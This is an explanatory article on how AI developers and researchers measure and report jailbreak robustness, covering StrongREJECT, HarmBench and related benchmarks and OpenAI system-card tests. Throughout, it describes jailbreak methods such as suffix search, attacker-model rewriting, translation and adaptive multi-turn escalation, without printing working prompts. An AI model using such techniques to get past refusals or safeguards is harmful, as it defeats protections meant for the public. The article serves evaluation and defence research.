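# How frontier AI developers report jailbreak robustness and which attacks they test

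## What is a jailbreak robustness figure made of?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, written to make an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, publish figures for how well each new model resists jailbreaks. Most of these figures appear in a system card, which some developers call a model card, the document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to about eighty pages, and the main jailbreak test of the model itself takes up little more than one. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub web page. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the results in OpenAI's cards come from offline tests rather than live use unless the company notes otherwise.

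Developers often report jailbreak robustness as a single number. OpenAI (2025) gave o3 a "not_unsafe" score of 0.97 on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of common jailbreak attacks, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. Another developer could report the same result as an attack success rate of 3%. Readers need to know what the test included to interpret either figure.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

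Developers first pretrain a large language model to continue text from a huge and varied body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why the refusals can fail. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual format or encoding without having learned to refuse it.

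To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle and tried them on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), even though earlier safety work had targeted those requests. The researchers also reversed the instructions inside one of the attacks while keeping its form. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden help on any request in the set, which is fair evidence that the original attack worked because of the conflict between aims rather than because the prompt was odd.

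The account has lasted, but it remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent and adds that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers evidence for the second half of the account from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

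Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not fix the problem by themselves. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has since reported much the same from practice in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk. He says that robustness has improved mainly because companies invested in extra training and in separate classifiers, programs that watch a conversation and flag harmful content, and that greater capability alone has brought only modest gains. So a modern product has defences outside the trained model, and a tester has to decide whether to switch them on.

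### The six ingredients

Six choices determine a jailbreak robustness figure: the forbidden requests, the attack, the system attacked, the number of attempts allowed, the grader, and the rule for combining individual verdicts into a rate.

A forbidden request is the harmful question or task that an attack tries to make a model answer or perform. The choice of requests matters because developers defend some subjects more strongly than others. Davies describes one model that the institute's team jailbroke in about five hours on a narrow class of biological requests and in about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A card could truthfully report strong resistance on those biological requests while users post failures in the other categories on the day of release.

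Attacks are broadly either static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the model's answers or defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a static test, which uses a stored set of adversarial prompts, and an adaptive one, in which attackers adjust their strategy over a conversation. The way a stored set was made can affect comparisons between models. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts in this one specifically to beat past GPT models, so the older models' lower scores on it were, as the company notes, expected.

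Many testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many forbidden requests without being rebuilt for each. Testers differ on how many requests it must work on.

Testers may attack the trained model alone (a model-only test) or the model together with its deployed filters and monitors (a whole-product test). OpenAI ran both of the Astra tests above on the model alone and says they measure only one layer of its protection. The distinction also matters when two products share a model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

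Outside testers of a whole product sometimes get grey-box access, meaning they can see internals that ordinary users cannot. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let testers read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see its classifiers' labels in real time. This access makes weak points easier to find, so testers may break the safeguards faster than an attacker without it would.

The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets before the model counts as having resisted the attack. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers could think that each attempt succeeds half the time. The estimate comes right after results for prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in material the model reads, so it may not describe jailbreaks alone.

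A person, a simple program or another AI model must then grade whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Graders make mistakes and apply different standards. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy. OpenAI scored answers in Astra's adaptive test by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

The last ingredient is the rule for adding up. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of forbidden requests, or of attempts, on which the grader judges the attack to have succeeded. The defender success rate is the share on which the model gave no unsafe help, and OpenAI's "not_unsafe" is a version of it. When both use the same verdicts and the same unit,

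$$\text{defender success rate} = 1 - \text{ASR},$$

so 0.97 and 3% describe one result. The two forms can leave different impressions, however. A rise from 0.97 to 0.99 looks slight, yet it cuts the ASR from 3% to 1%, a third of what it was.

Subtracting the refusal rate from one gives the attack success rate (ASR) only if every answer is either a refusal or a successful attack. Wei and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for answers that neither refused nor addressed the request, so the share of outright refusals and the ASR from their data would not add up to one.

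The card's jailbreak section gives perhaps half of the six ingredients behind o3's 0.97. OpenAI names the benchmark, so readers can look up the requests and attacks, and says that an automatic grader checked answers against company policy. It does not say how many requests were used, how many attempts were allowed, or whether any production filters were running. The number of requests matters because one answer can noticeably change the score on a small test. In a neighbouring test of plain harmful requests, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda by correctly refusing 28 of 30 prompts, and one more refusal would have raised its score to 0.97.

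### A hundred invented requests

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 forbidden requests, once each, using one static attack and with no filters running. A request counts as broken if any allowed attempt succeeds. The grader counted any answer that engaged with the request as a success, and found ten successes. The table changes one of these conditions at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| What the tester changes | Successes | ASR | Defender success rate |
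|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10 of 100 requests | 10% | 0.90 |
| Requests: drops 50 easy ones that the model refused anyway | 10 of 50 requests | 20% | 0.80 |
| Attack: uses a newer static attack | 30 of 100 requests | 30% | 0.70 |
| System: turns on the product's filters, which stop eight of the ten | 2 of 100 requests | 2% | 0.98 |
| Attempts: allows ten tries per request | 28 of 100 requests | 28% | 0.72 |
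| Grader: counts only accurate, usable help | 4 of 100 requests | 4% | 0.96 |
| Rule: keeps the ten tries, but counts attempts instead of requests | 100 of 1,000 attempts | 10% | 0.90 |

The trained model is the same in every row, but its ASR ranges from 2% to 30%. The second row uses the same answers as the first and changes only the denominator. The last row reuses the verdicts from the ten-try test and gives 10% again, although the attacker in that test got forbidden help on 28 requests, not ten.

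### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two published attack success rates often cannot show which model is safer. The paper, written by researchers at Microsoft, uses tools from statistics and from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as democracy or the health of an economy.

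In their account an ASR is an estimate, and the first job is to say what it estimates. A threat model does this by specifying a success criterion $s$ (what would truly count as a harmful answer), a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of forbidden requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Write $P$ for a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau$ for the attack that rewrites it, and $L$ for the system that answers. With one try per request, the quantity of interest is the probability

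$$\alpha_{1} = \mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\,\right].$$

Now suppose the attacker gets $K$ tries at the same request and needs only one to work. Write $R_1$ to $R_K$ for the system's answers to those tries. The quantity becomes

$$\alpha_{K} = \Pr\big(\,s(R_k;P)=1 \ \text{for at least one } k \le K\,\big).$$

Papers use "ASR" for estimates of both quantities. A real test has neither $\mathcal{D}$ nor $s$, so it uses a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a grader in place of $s$, and reports the share of successes it finds.

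Two conditions are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be comparable. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that no sample size could correct.

In a 2023 study of Llama 2, an open model, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival. Their attack generated 392 answers per request under varied settings and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival got a single answer per request. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the attacks, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers, because repeated tries alone raise a success rate.

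The other condition, measurement validity, is that each figure accurately measures what it is meant to measure. A grader that errs more often on one model's answers than on another's can make equally safe models appear to differ. A figure can also be inaccurate because some of the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study's set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, focusing on the ten about political activities. Under OpenAI's usage policy, complying would have been a clear violation for one of the ten, borderline for seven, and plainly allowed for two. A high "attack success rate" on such a list partly counts models answering acceptable requests.

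Two models' scores on an identical test aren't comparable if the developer trained the newer model on that benchmark. Testers may also need different procedures to measure the same thing fairly, such as toxic speech in English and in French.

The conditions apply only when comparing rates. A red team can prove that safeguards can fail by finding one working universal jailbreak, without calculating a percentage. But the problem is common enough in published scores that OpenAI warns about it in the Astra card's section on difficult harmful requests. OpenAI says that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

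ASRs measured with different numbers of tries can sometimes still be compared. If an attacker succeeds on 3% of requests within ten tries each, the first try alone succeeded on at most 3%. So if one model has a lower ASR after ten tries than another has after one, and the other five ingredients match, the first model did better on that test. If the model that faced ten tries has the higher ASR, the two figures don't show which model did better.

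## What do StrongREJECT and HarmBench test, and how do they score an answer?

StrongREJECT, on which o3 scored 0.97, and HarmBench both date from February 2024, and researchers were still using them in autumn 2026. Each combines a list of forbidden requests with a grader. StrongREJECT's grader rates how useful an answer would be to the attacker, while HarmBench's checks whether the model complied or clearly tried to.

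### Why researchers built them

Both teams distrusted the attack success rates (ASRs) in published papers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers often exaggerated how well their attacks worked. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the opening of one alarming answer. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found only empty advice about planning, gathering materials and testing.

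In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) were more concerned that nobody could compare results across papers. They found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Earlier papers had also overlooked the effect of how much text the model could write before grading. Changing that length changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when testers graded answers by searching for fixed phrases. HarmBench sets the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

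The request lists of the time also had faults. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list from 2023, asked for bomb-making instructions. When Mazeika and colleagues merged the AdvBench requests that meant the same thing, 58 remained. Other lists included questions that no model could answer, such as one asking for a diagnosis without giving the symptoms. Some requests weren't really forbidden. GPT-4 readily answered one about edible cannabis, which is legal in many places.

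### StrongREJECT's requests and rubric

StrongREJECT has 313 requests, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation and deception, violence, and sexual content. Souly and colleagues, based at UC Berkeley, chose categories that the usage policies of five AI companies all prohibit. They produced 221 of the requests themselves and took the rest from earlier lists, after removing near-duplicates, requests that popular models readily answered, and anything vague or unanswerable.

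StrongREJECT also limits how dangerous its requests can be. A person with internet access had to be able to write a good answer within an hour, so that researchers could publish their results without spreading dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak that succeeds on StrongREJECT therefore shows that a model gave help it should have refused, though that help was already easy to find.

To grade the answers, Souly and colleagues wrote a rubric for another model to follow, usually GPT-4o-mini in their own tests. The grader decides whether the answer refuses the request, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

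$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Imagine that a model answers a request for help with insurance fraud. It describes a believable scheme but leaves out much of the detail, so the grader gives it 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These become 0.5 and 0.75 on the new scale, and the score is

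$$(1-0)\times\frac{0.5+0.75}{2}=0.625.$$

A warning that fraud is illegal wouldn't lower the score, because the rubric requires the grader to ignore disclaimers in an answer like this. If the answer had included nothing specific enough to help, the grader would have had to count it as a refusal and score it 0.

An average StrongREJECT score differs from an ASR because it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Ten answers average 0.5 if five score 1 and five score 0, but also if all ten score 0.5 and none fully helps the attacker. To report an ASR, a tester has to decide what score counts as a success.

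Souly and colleagues compared the rubric's scores with those of five paid labellers, who rated 1,361 answers from four models under 17 attacks. On the 0-to-1 scale, the rubric's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than the labellers'. The team also tested a crude method, common at the time, that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Its scores were on average 0.484 higher than the labellers', and its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo was, if anything, the reverse of theirs. HarmBench's grader was nearly as accurate as the rubric, with an average error of 0.090 per answer compared with 0.077.

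The labellers were told to pretend to be malicious users and rate how much each answer would help them, which is also what the rubric is meant to measure. The result is good evidence that the rubric measures usefulness, but it doesn't show whether usefulness is the right standard.

### Attacks that make answers worse

Souly and colleagues then ran 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most attacks scored below 0.2 on GPT-4o, and scores were usually well below those reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. The strongest attacks used one model to rewrite requests for another, and the best of them scored 0.74 on GPT-4o. But an attacker who tried every attack on each request and kept the best result would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o.

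The researchers suspected that many attacks overcame refusals but left the model less able to answer well. A low score from an ordinary model doesn't show this, because it could come from refusals or from poor answers. So they ran two experiments in which refusals played no part. In one, they tried the attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the attacks applied to each question. In both, the attacks that had most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

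This helps explain why phrase searches had made so many attacks look strong. But the team also used a phrase search to measure how much each attack reduced refusals, so an attack that made a model write gibberish would have counted as very good at overcoming them. That could account for some of the pattern. The pattern is also only a tendency, and the attacks that used a second model to rewrite requests still drew out useful answers.

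### HarmBench's requests, attacks and classifier

HarmBench has 510 requests, which Mazeika and colleagues call behaviours. Of these, 200 are standard requests like AdvBench's and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Another 100 are "contextual" requests that come with a passage of background, such as a profile of a voter the model is asked to mislead. The other 110 come with an image. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, illegal drugs, misinformation and harassment.

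HarmBench includes supporting passages and images so that a search engine could not easily replace the model. In a small check, one researcher took 20 requests from each of several lists and searched Google for help with them. The searches turned up help for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of the contextual requests, which come with a supporting passage. The team also tried to remove requests that many people might make for good reasons. Someone who asks for encryption code, for example, could be writing security software or ransomware.

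A HarmBench test has three separate steps. An attack method first turns each request into one or more test prompts. The target model then answers them, and finally a classifier compares each answer with the original request. If attack $g$ turns request $y$ into prompts $x_1$ to $x_N$, model $f$ answers them, and classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\text{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),y\big).$$

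A tester can change the attack or the model and keep everything else the same. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, including versions of Llama 2, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Some methods automatically search for a string of characters to add to a request, some use an attacker model to rewrite the request, and one inserts it into templates written by people. The models weren't all tested under quite the same conditions, because the team couldn't switch off the filters around Claude and Gemini.

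Success rates depended heavily on the attack. The team had trained one model, R2D2, to resist an automatic search method called GCG, which succeeded on it only 5.5% of the time. On the same requests, scored by the same classifier, an attack that used another model to repeatedly rewrite each request succeeded 60.8% of the time. None of the attacks worked well on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one of them. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

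Averages also didn't show how attack success rates differed between subjects. Attacks on Llama 2 and the GPT models succeeded most often for misinformation, while attacks on Baichuan 2 and Starling, two other open model families, succeeded most often for chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

HarmBench uses a classifier to label each answer as a success or a failure for the attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained it from Llama 2 13B on GPT-4's judgements, and it agreed with human labels on about 93% of a validation set. Vague or very short answers don't count as successes. A harmful program with bugs does count if it is a clear attempt at the task, because the team wanted to separate a model's safety from its ability. For copyright requests, a different program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer.

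The imagined answer about insurance fraud, which scored 0.625 on StrongREJECT, would probably count as a full success on HarmBench. This difference matters most when comparing models of different ability. A weak model can look safer on StrongREJECT because its harmful answers are poor, a problem HarmBench largely avoids. But StrongREJECT gives a better idea of what an attacker would gain.

### AdvBench and JailbreakBench

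*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced both AdvBench and GCG. Half of AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow them. The paper allows for human judgement of what counts as a reasonable attempt, although Mazeika and colleagues list AdvBench's grading as a phrase search. The other half consists of exact harmful sentences that the attacker must make the model produce.

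*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It pairs each one with a harmless request on the same subject to expose models that avoid jailbreaks by refusing too much. Llama 2, for example, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. JailbreakBench also archives the exact prompts that earlier attacks produced, so others can repeat the tests. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the grader over HarmBench's classifier because the classifier more often labeled harmless answers as jailbreaks.

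| Benchmark | Forbidden requests | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 instructions, plus 500 exact sentences | A reasonable attempt, or the exact sentence |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | No fixed line: a score from 0 to 1 for usefulness |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510, including 110 with images | A clear attempt, or the actual text for copyright |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100, plus 100 harmless ones | A "yes" from Llama 3 70B |

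Three of these papers tested GCG on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, building a separate attack for each request. The ASR was 56% on AdvBench, 32.5% on HarmBench's text requests and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute the low JailbreakBench figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter grader. The copyright requests, which rarely succeeded, also lowered HarmBench's figure. The tests differed in other ways, such as the length of the answers, so the three figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

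### What "we ran StrongREJECT" can mean

The StrongREJECT software package keeps requests, attacks and graders separate, so testers can choose which ones to use. Two StrongREJECT scores can therefore be based on different requests, attacks and graders.

Some testers send the requests without any attack. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats StrongREJECT as 313 prompts that a model should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also uses the 313 requests, but replaces the rubric with two graders, one to flag unsafe answers and one to detect refusals. These tests can show whether a model refuses plain harmful requests, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks.

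Others combine the requests with known attacks. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a test with 100 sampled prompts and several attack techniques for each. Its main measure, "goodness@0.1", is the model's safety against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.22 before the researchers' extra training and 0.84 after. An average over all the techniques would probably have made the original model look safer, because most attacks fail. OpenAI's test of o3 also used common attacks, but the company graded the answers against its own policies.

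A study can also use the rubric without the requests, or test a new attack. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on models with surrounding filters, does both. It ran its own attack on StrongREJECT's requests, then used the same rubric on ClearHarm, a newer set of requests that have no innocent use. It counted only answers with the highest possible score as successes, so the insurance fraud answer would be a failed attack.

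Papers also use the name HarmBench for different sets of prompts. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* uses it for only the 100 contextual requests, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses it for a set of 200 prompts. *Safety for Whom?* lists 602 HarmBench prompts, more than the original benchmark contained.

Sample size matters as well. Souly and colleagues calculated that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within

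$$1.64\times\sqrt{0.25/313}\approx 0.046$$

with 90% confidence in the worst case. With 100 requests the margin grows to about 0.082. They designed StrongREJECT for researchers who need quick tests of new attacks, and warned that it is too small to be a definitive measure of a model's robustness. Developers, they said, should add larger tests.

### How the request sets have aged

Bare requests from these lists no longer distinguish strong models very well. This was likely from the start for StrongREJECT, because its creators selected requests that the leading models of 2024 already refused. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* uses a mixture of five benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, HarmBench and AdvBench. Some models, particularly OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of these prompts that the researchers added 500 borderline ones for part of their analysis.

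The requests have also been public for years, and developers can train on them. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this, so they set aside 100 HarmBench requests for developing attacks and defences and told researchers not to tune anything on the other 410. Some later researchers have trained models on HarmBench but tested them on other sets. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, describes safety training built from HarmBench requests and reports jailbreak results on sets including ClearHarm. *REACT* (2026), a study of controlling models' written reasoning, uses only 273 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, to keep the test independent of its training material.

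It is unclear how much this exposure inflates scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter model that sorts safe prompts from harmful ones, was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones. The new prompts also hid their purpose better, so they may have been harder even for a filter that had seen neither set in training. This result is for a filter, and a chat model's refusals might not show the same gap.

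*Intent Laundering* (2026) shows that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of words and phrases that make a harmful purpose obvious, and argues that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way. If so, a model could do well on these benchmarks by reacting to those words and still help someone who avoids them.

Some requests on the early lists were never clearly harmful. When Souly and colleagues drew on those lists, they dropped the political and lobbying categories because models almost always answered such requests. The remaining categories can also become outdated when companies change their policies. They noted that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses. After such a change, a model may lose marks for an answer its developer allows.

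Researchers still use the old lists. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, November 2026) applied the same nine types of attack to requests from AdvBench and from MaliciousInstruct, the 2023 list with the cannabis question. The target model, Qwen2.5-7B, had refused every request when asked plainly. Under attack, its non-refusal rate was 58.1% on MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% on AdvBench. Adjusting for the lists' different mixes of subjects reduced the gap from 15.3 points to 11.4, and the uncertainty range then included zero.

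## How has OpenAI's jailbreak reporting changed?

In December 2024 OpenAI tested its models against collections of jailbreaks that people had already found. By September 2026 it was using other AI models to write the attacks, and some of its automated attackers could change tactics during a conversation. It had also started to report how well a model resists jailbreaks as the attacker gets more attempts.

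The table lists tests from the jailbreak sections of five system cards. Where a result is listed as a chart, OpenAI published a graph without a table of values.

| Card | Date | Test | Attack | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | StrongREJECT, plus three sets of known jailbreaks | Static | goodness@0.1 on StrongREJECT | Chart: o1 models ahead of GPT-4o |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Human-sourced jailbreaks | Static | not_unsafe | o3 1.00, o4-mini 0.99 |
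| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | StrongREJECT | Static | not_unsafe | o3 0.97, o4-mini 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | StrongREJECT | Static | Score out of 1 | GPT-5.2 Instant 0.878 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Multi-turn attackers | Adaptive | Worst-case defender success | Chart: GPT-5.6 Sol similar to GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Prompts written by attacker models | Static | Defender success rate | 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the subject |
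| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Multi-turn attackers | Adaptive | Worst-case defender success | Chart: Astra ahead of earlier models |

### Tests built from known jailbreaks

o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in text before it answers. For its card, OpenAI (2024) ran four jailbreak tests. One used jailbreaks from real ChatGPT conversations, and another used jailbreaks that human red teamers had written. A third added publicly known jailbreaks to requests from OpenAI's standard test of forbidden content. The fourth was StrongREJECT, on which the o1 models improved most over GPT-4o.

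OpenAI scored StrongREJECT by goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques on each request. If a model resists 27 of 30 techniques on one request, its average is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is 0 because the three techniques that worked make up the most effective tenth.

Four months later, OpenAI reported only two of the four tests for o3 and o4-mini. On the human-sourced jailbreaks, o3 scored 1.00, o4-mini 0.99 and o1 0.97. On StrongREJECT, o3 scored 0.97, o4-mini 0.96 and o1 0.97. OpenAI concluded that the new models were about as robust as o1. Because o1 already scored close to the maximum, the tests could hardly have shown a large improvement.

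The StrongREJECT measure had changed too. The o3 card reported the rate of answers that were not unsafe, and it didn't mention goodness@0.1. So although both cards include o1, its April 2025 score of 0.97 doesn't measure the same thing as its December 2024 score.

Another result in the o3 card suggests that the known jailbreaks had become easy for o3 to resist. On a harder set of forbidden requests, which OpenAI reported separately from the jailbreak tests, o3 scored 0.92 overall and 0.82 on threatening hate speech. It failed more often on those requests than on either jailbreak test. The sets contain different requests, so this doesn't mean that adding a jailbreak made o3 safer. But the harder requests gave readers more information about o3's weak points than the jailbreak tests did.

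### The end of StrongREJECT

OpenAI was still using StrongREJECT in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has a jailbreak section. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, found in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* that attackers could still get harmful material out of GPT-5.2. As support, it cited the card's StrongREJECT score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, a version built for quick replies.

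By July 2026, OpenAI had switched to a different jailbreak test. The jailbreak section for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention StrongREJECT or explain the change. OpenAI dropped StrongREJECT at some point in those seven months, during which it also published cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The most likely reason is saturation, meaning models score so well on a test that the test no longer shows differences between them. OpenAI has given this reason for changing other tests. It introduced a set of difficult requests based on real conversations because its standard tests of forbidden content had become "relatively saturated". In September 2026, OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. On one of them, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000.

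o3's 0.97 on StrongREJECT fits this explanation, but GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.878 fits it less well. At least one recent model still had clear room to improve, so saturation may not be the whole story.

The change made OpenAI's results harder to check. StrongREJECT's requests and software are public, so outsiders can run a similar test on any model they can access. The later system cards describe the new tests but don't include the prompts or the attackers.

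### An attacker that adapts

In OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-5.6, attackers can probe the model, adapt to its answers and escalate over several messages. OpenAI derived their strategies from its internal red-teaming exercises. The grading depends on whether the responses meaningfully help someone cause harm. OpenAI tested the model without the full set of production safeguards.

OpenAI reports the result as a worst-case defender success rate. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In the notation used earlier for repeated tries, this is

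$$D(n)=1-\alpha_n,$$

which can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the rate would be

$$D(n)=(1-p)^n.$$

A model can score very well against one jailbreak attempt and poorly against a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the model would hold out 99% of the time against one attempt, 90% against ten and 37% against a hundred. A measured curve would have a different shape, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others and so real attempts aren't independent.

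Grading mistakes build up in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks one safe conversation in 200 as harmful, a model that never gives unsafe help would score 0.995 with one attempt but only $0.995^{100}\approx0.61$ with a hundred. OpenAI warned that when many attempts are allowed, both the model and the grader have to withstand every one, and it expected those scores to vary more.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, performed about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI called the results, which included some regressions from earlier models, "directional rather than definitive". It was still changing the test and expected models' relative performance to change with it. The chart therefore shows only that GPT-5.6 Sol was not clearly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5 Thinking when OpenAI tested the models by themselves.

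This model-only test measures the model's own refusals, so it would not have covered much of OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6. In a later post about Astra, OpenAI says it had significantly improved the safeguards around GPT-5.6, partly by adding new classifiers. For Astra, it did further work on the model's own refusals.

### The two Astra tests

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a static test alongside the adaptive one. For the static test, OpenAI instructed attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models by writing a fixed set of prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. The attackers included GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent. Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, meaning one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

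Each score below is the percentage of attacks on which the model gave no unsafe help. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in a limited sample of prompts. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to the card on 22 September.

| Model | Biology: high risk | Biology: severe | Violence: moderate | Violence: severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
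| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5 (8.3–14.9) | 12.1 (8.8–15.5) | 22.3 (18.1–26.5) | 38.0 (33.1–43.0) | 57.0 (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) |
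| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

The jailbreak section doesn't give the number of prompts, but the intervals allow a rough estimate. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, a score $p$ with an interval reaching $h$ to either side implies about

$$n\approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity score gives $0.59\times0.41\times(1.96/0.051)^2\approx357$. The older models' other scores mostly give between 350 and 400. So Astra's 8.5% failure rate on cybersecurity represents roughly 30 successful attacks, and its 1.8% on severe biology about seven.

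With that many prompts, the large gaps between Astra and the two older models can't be due to chance. But OpenAI aimed the prompts at earlier models, so it expected the older models to score low, and the intervals don't account for this. OpenAI also says those scores don't represent how the older models perform in real use.

In an extreme case, this effect could make two equally robust models look very different. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI can't have filtered its prompts that strictly against GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 59% of the cybersecurity prompts. Still, the table doesn't show how much of the gap of more than 90 points on high-risk biology comes from improvements in Astra and how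 much from aiming the prompts at its predecessors.

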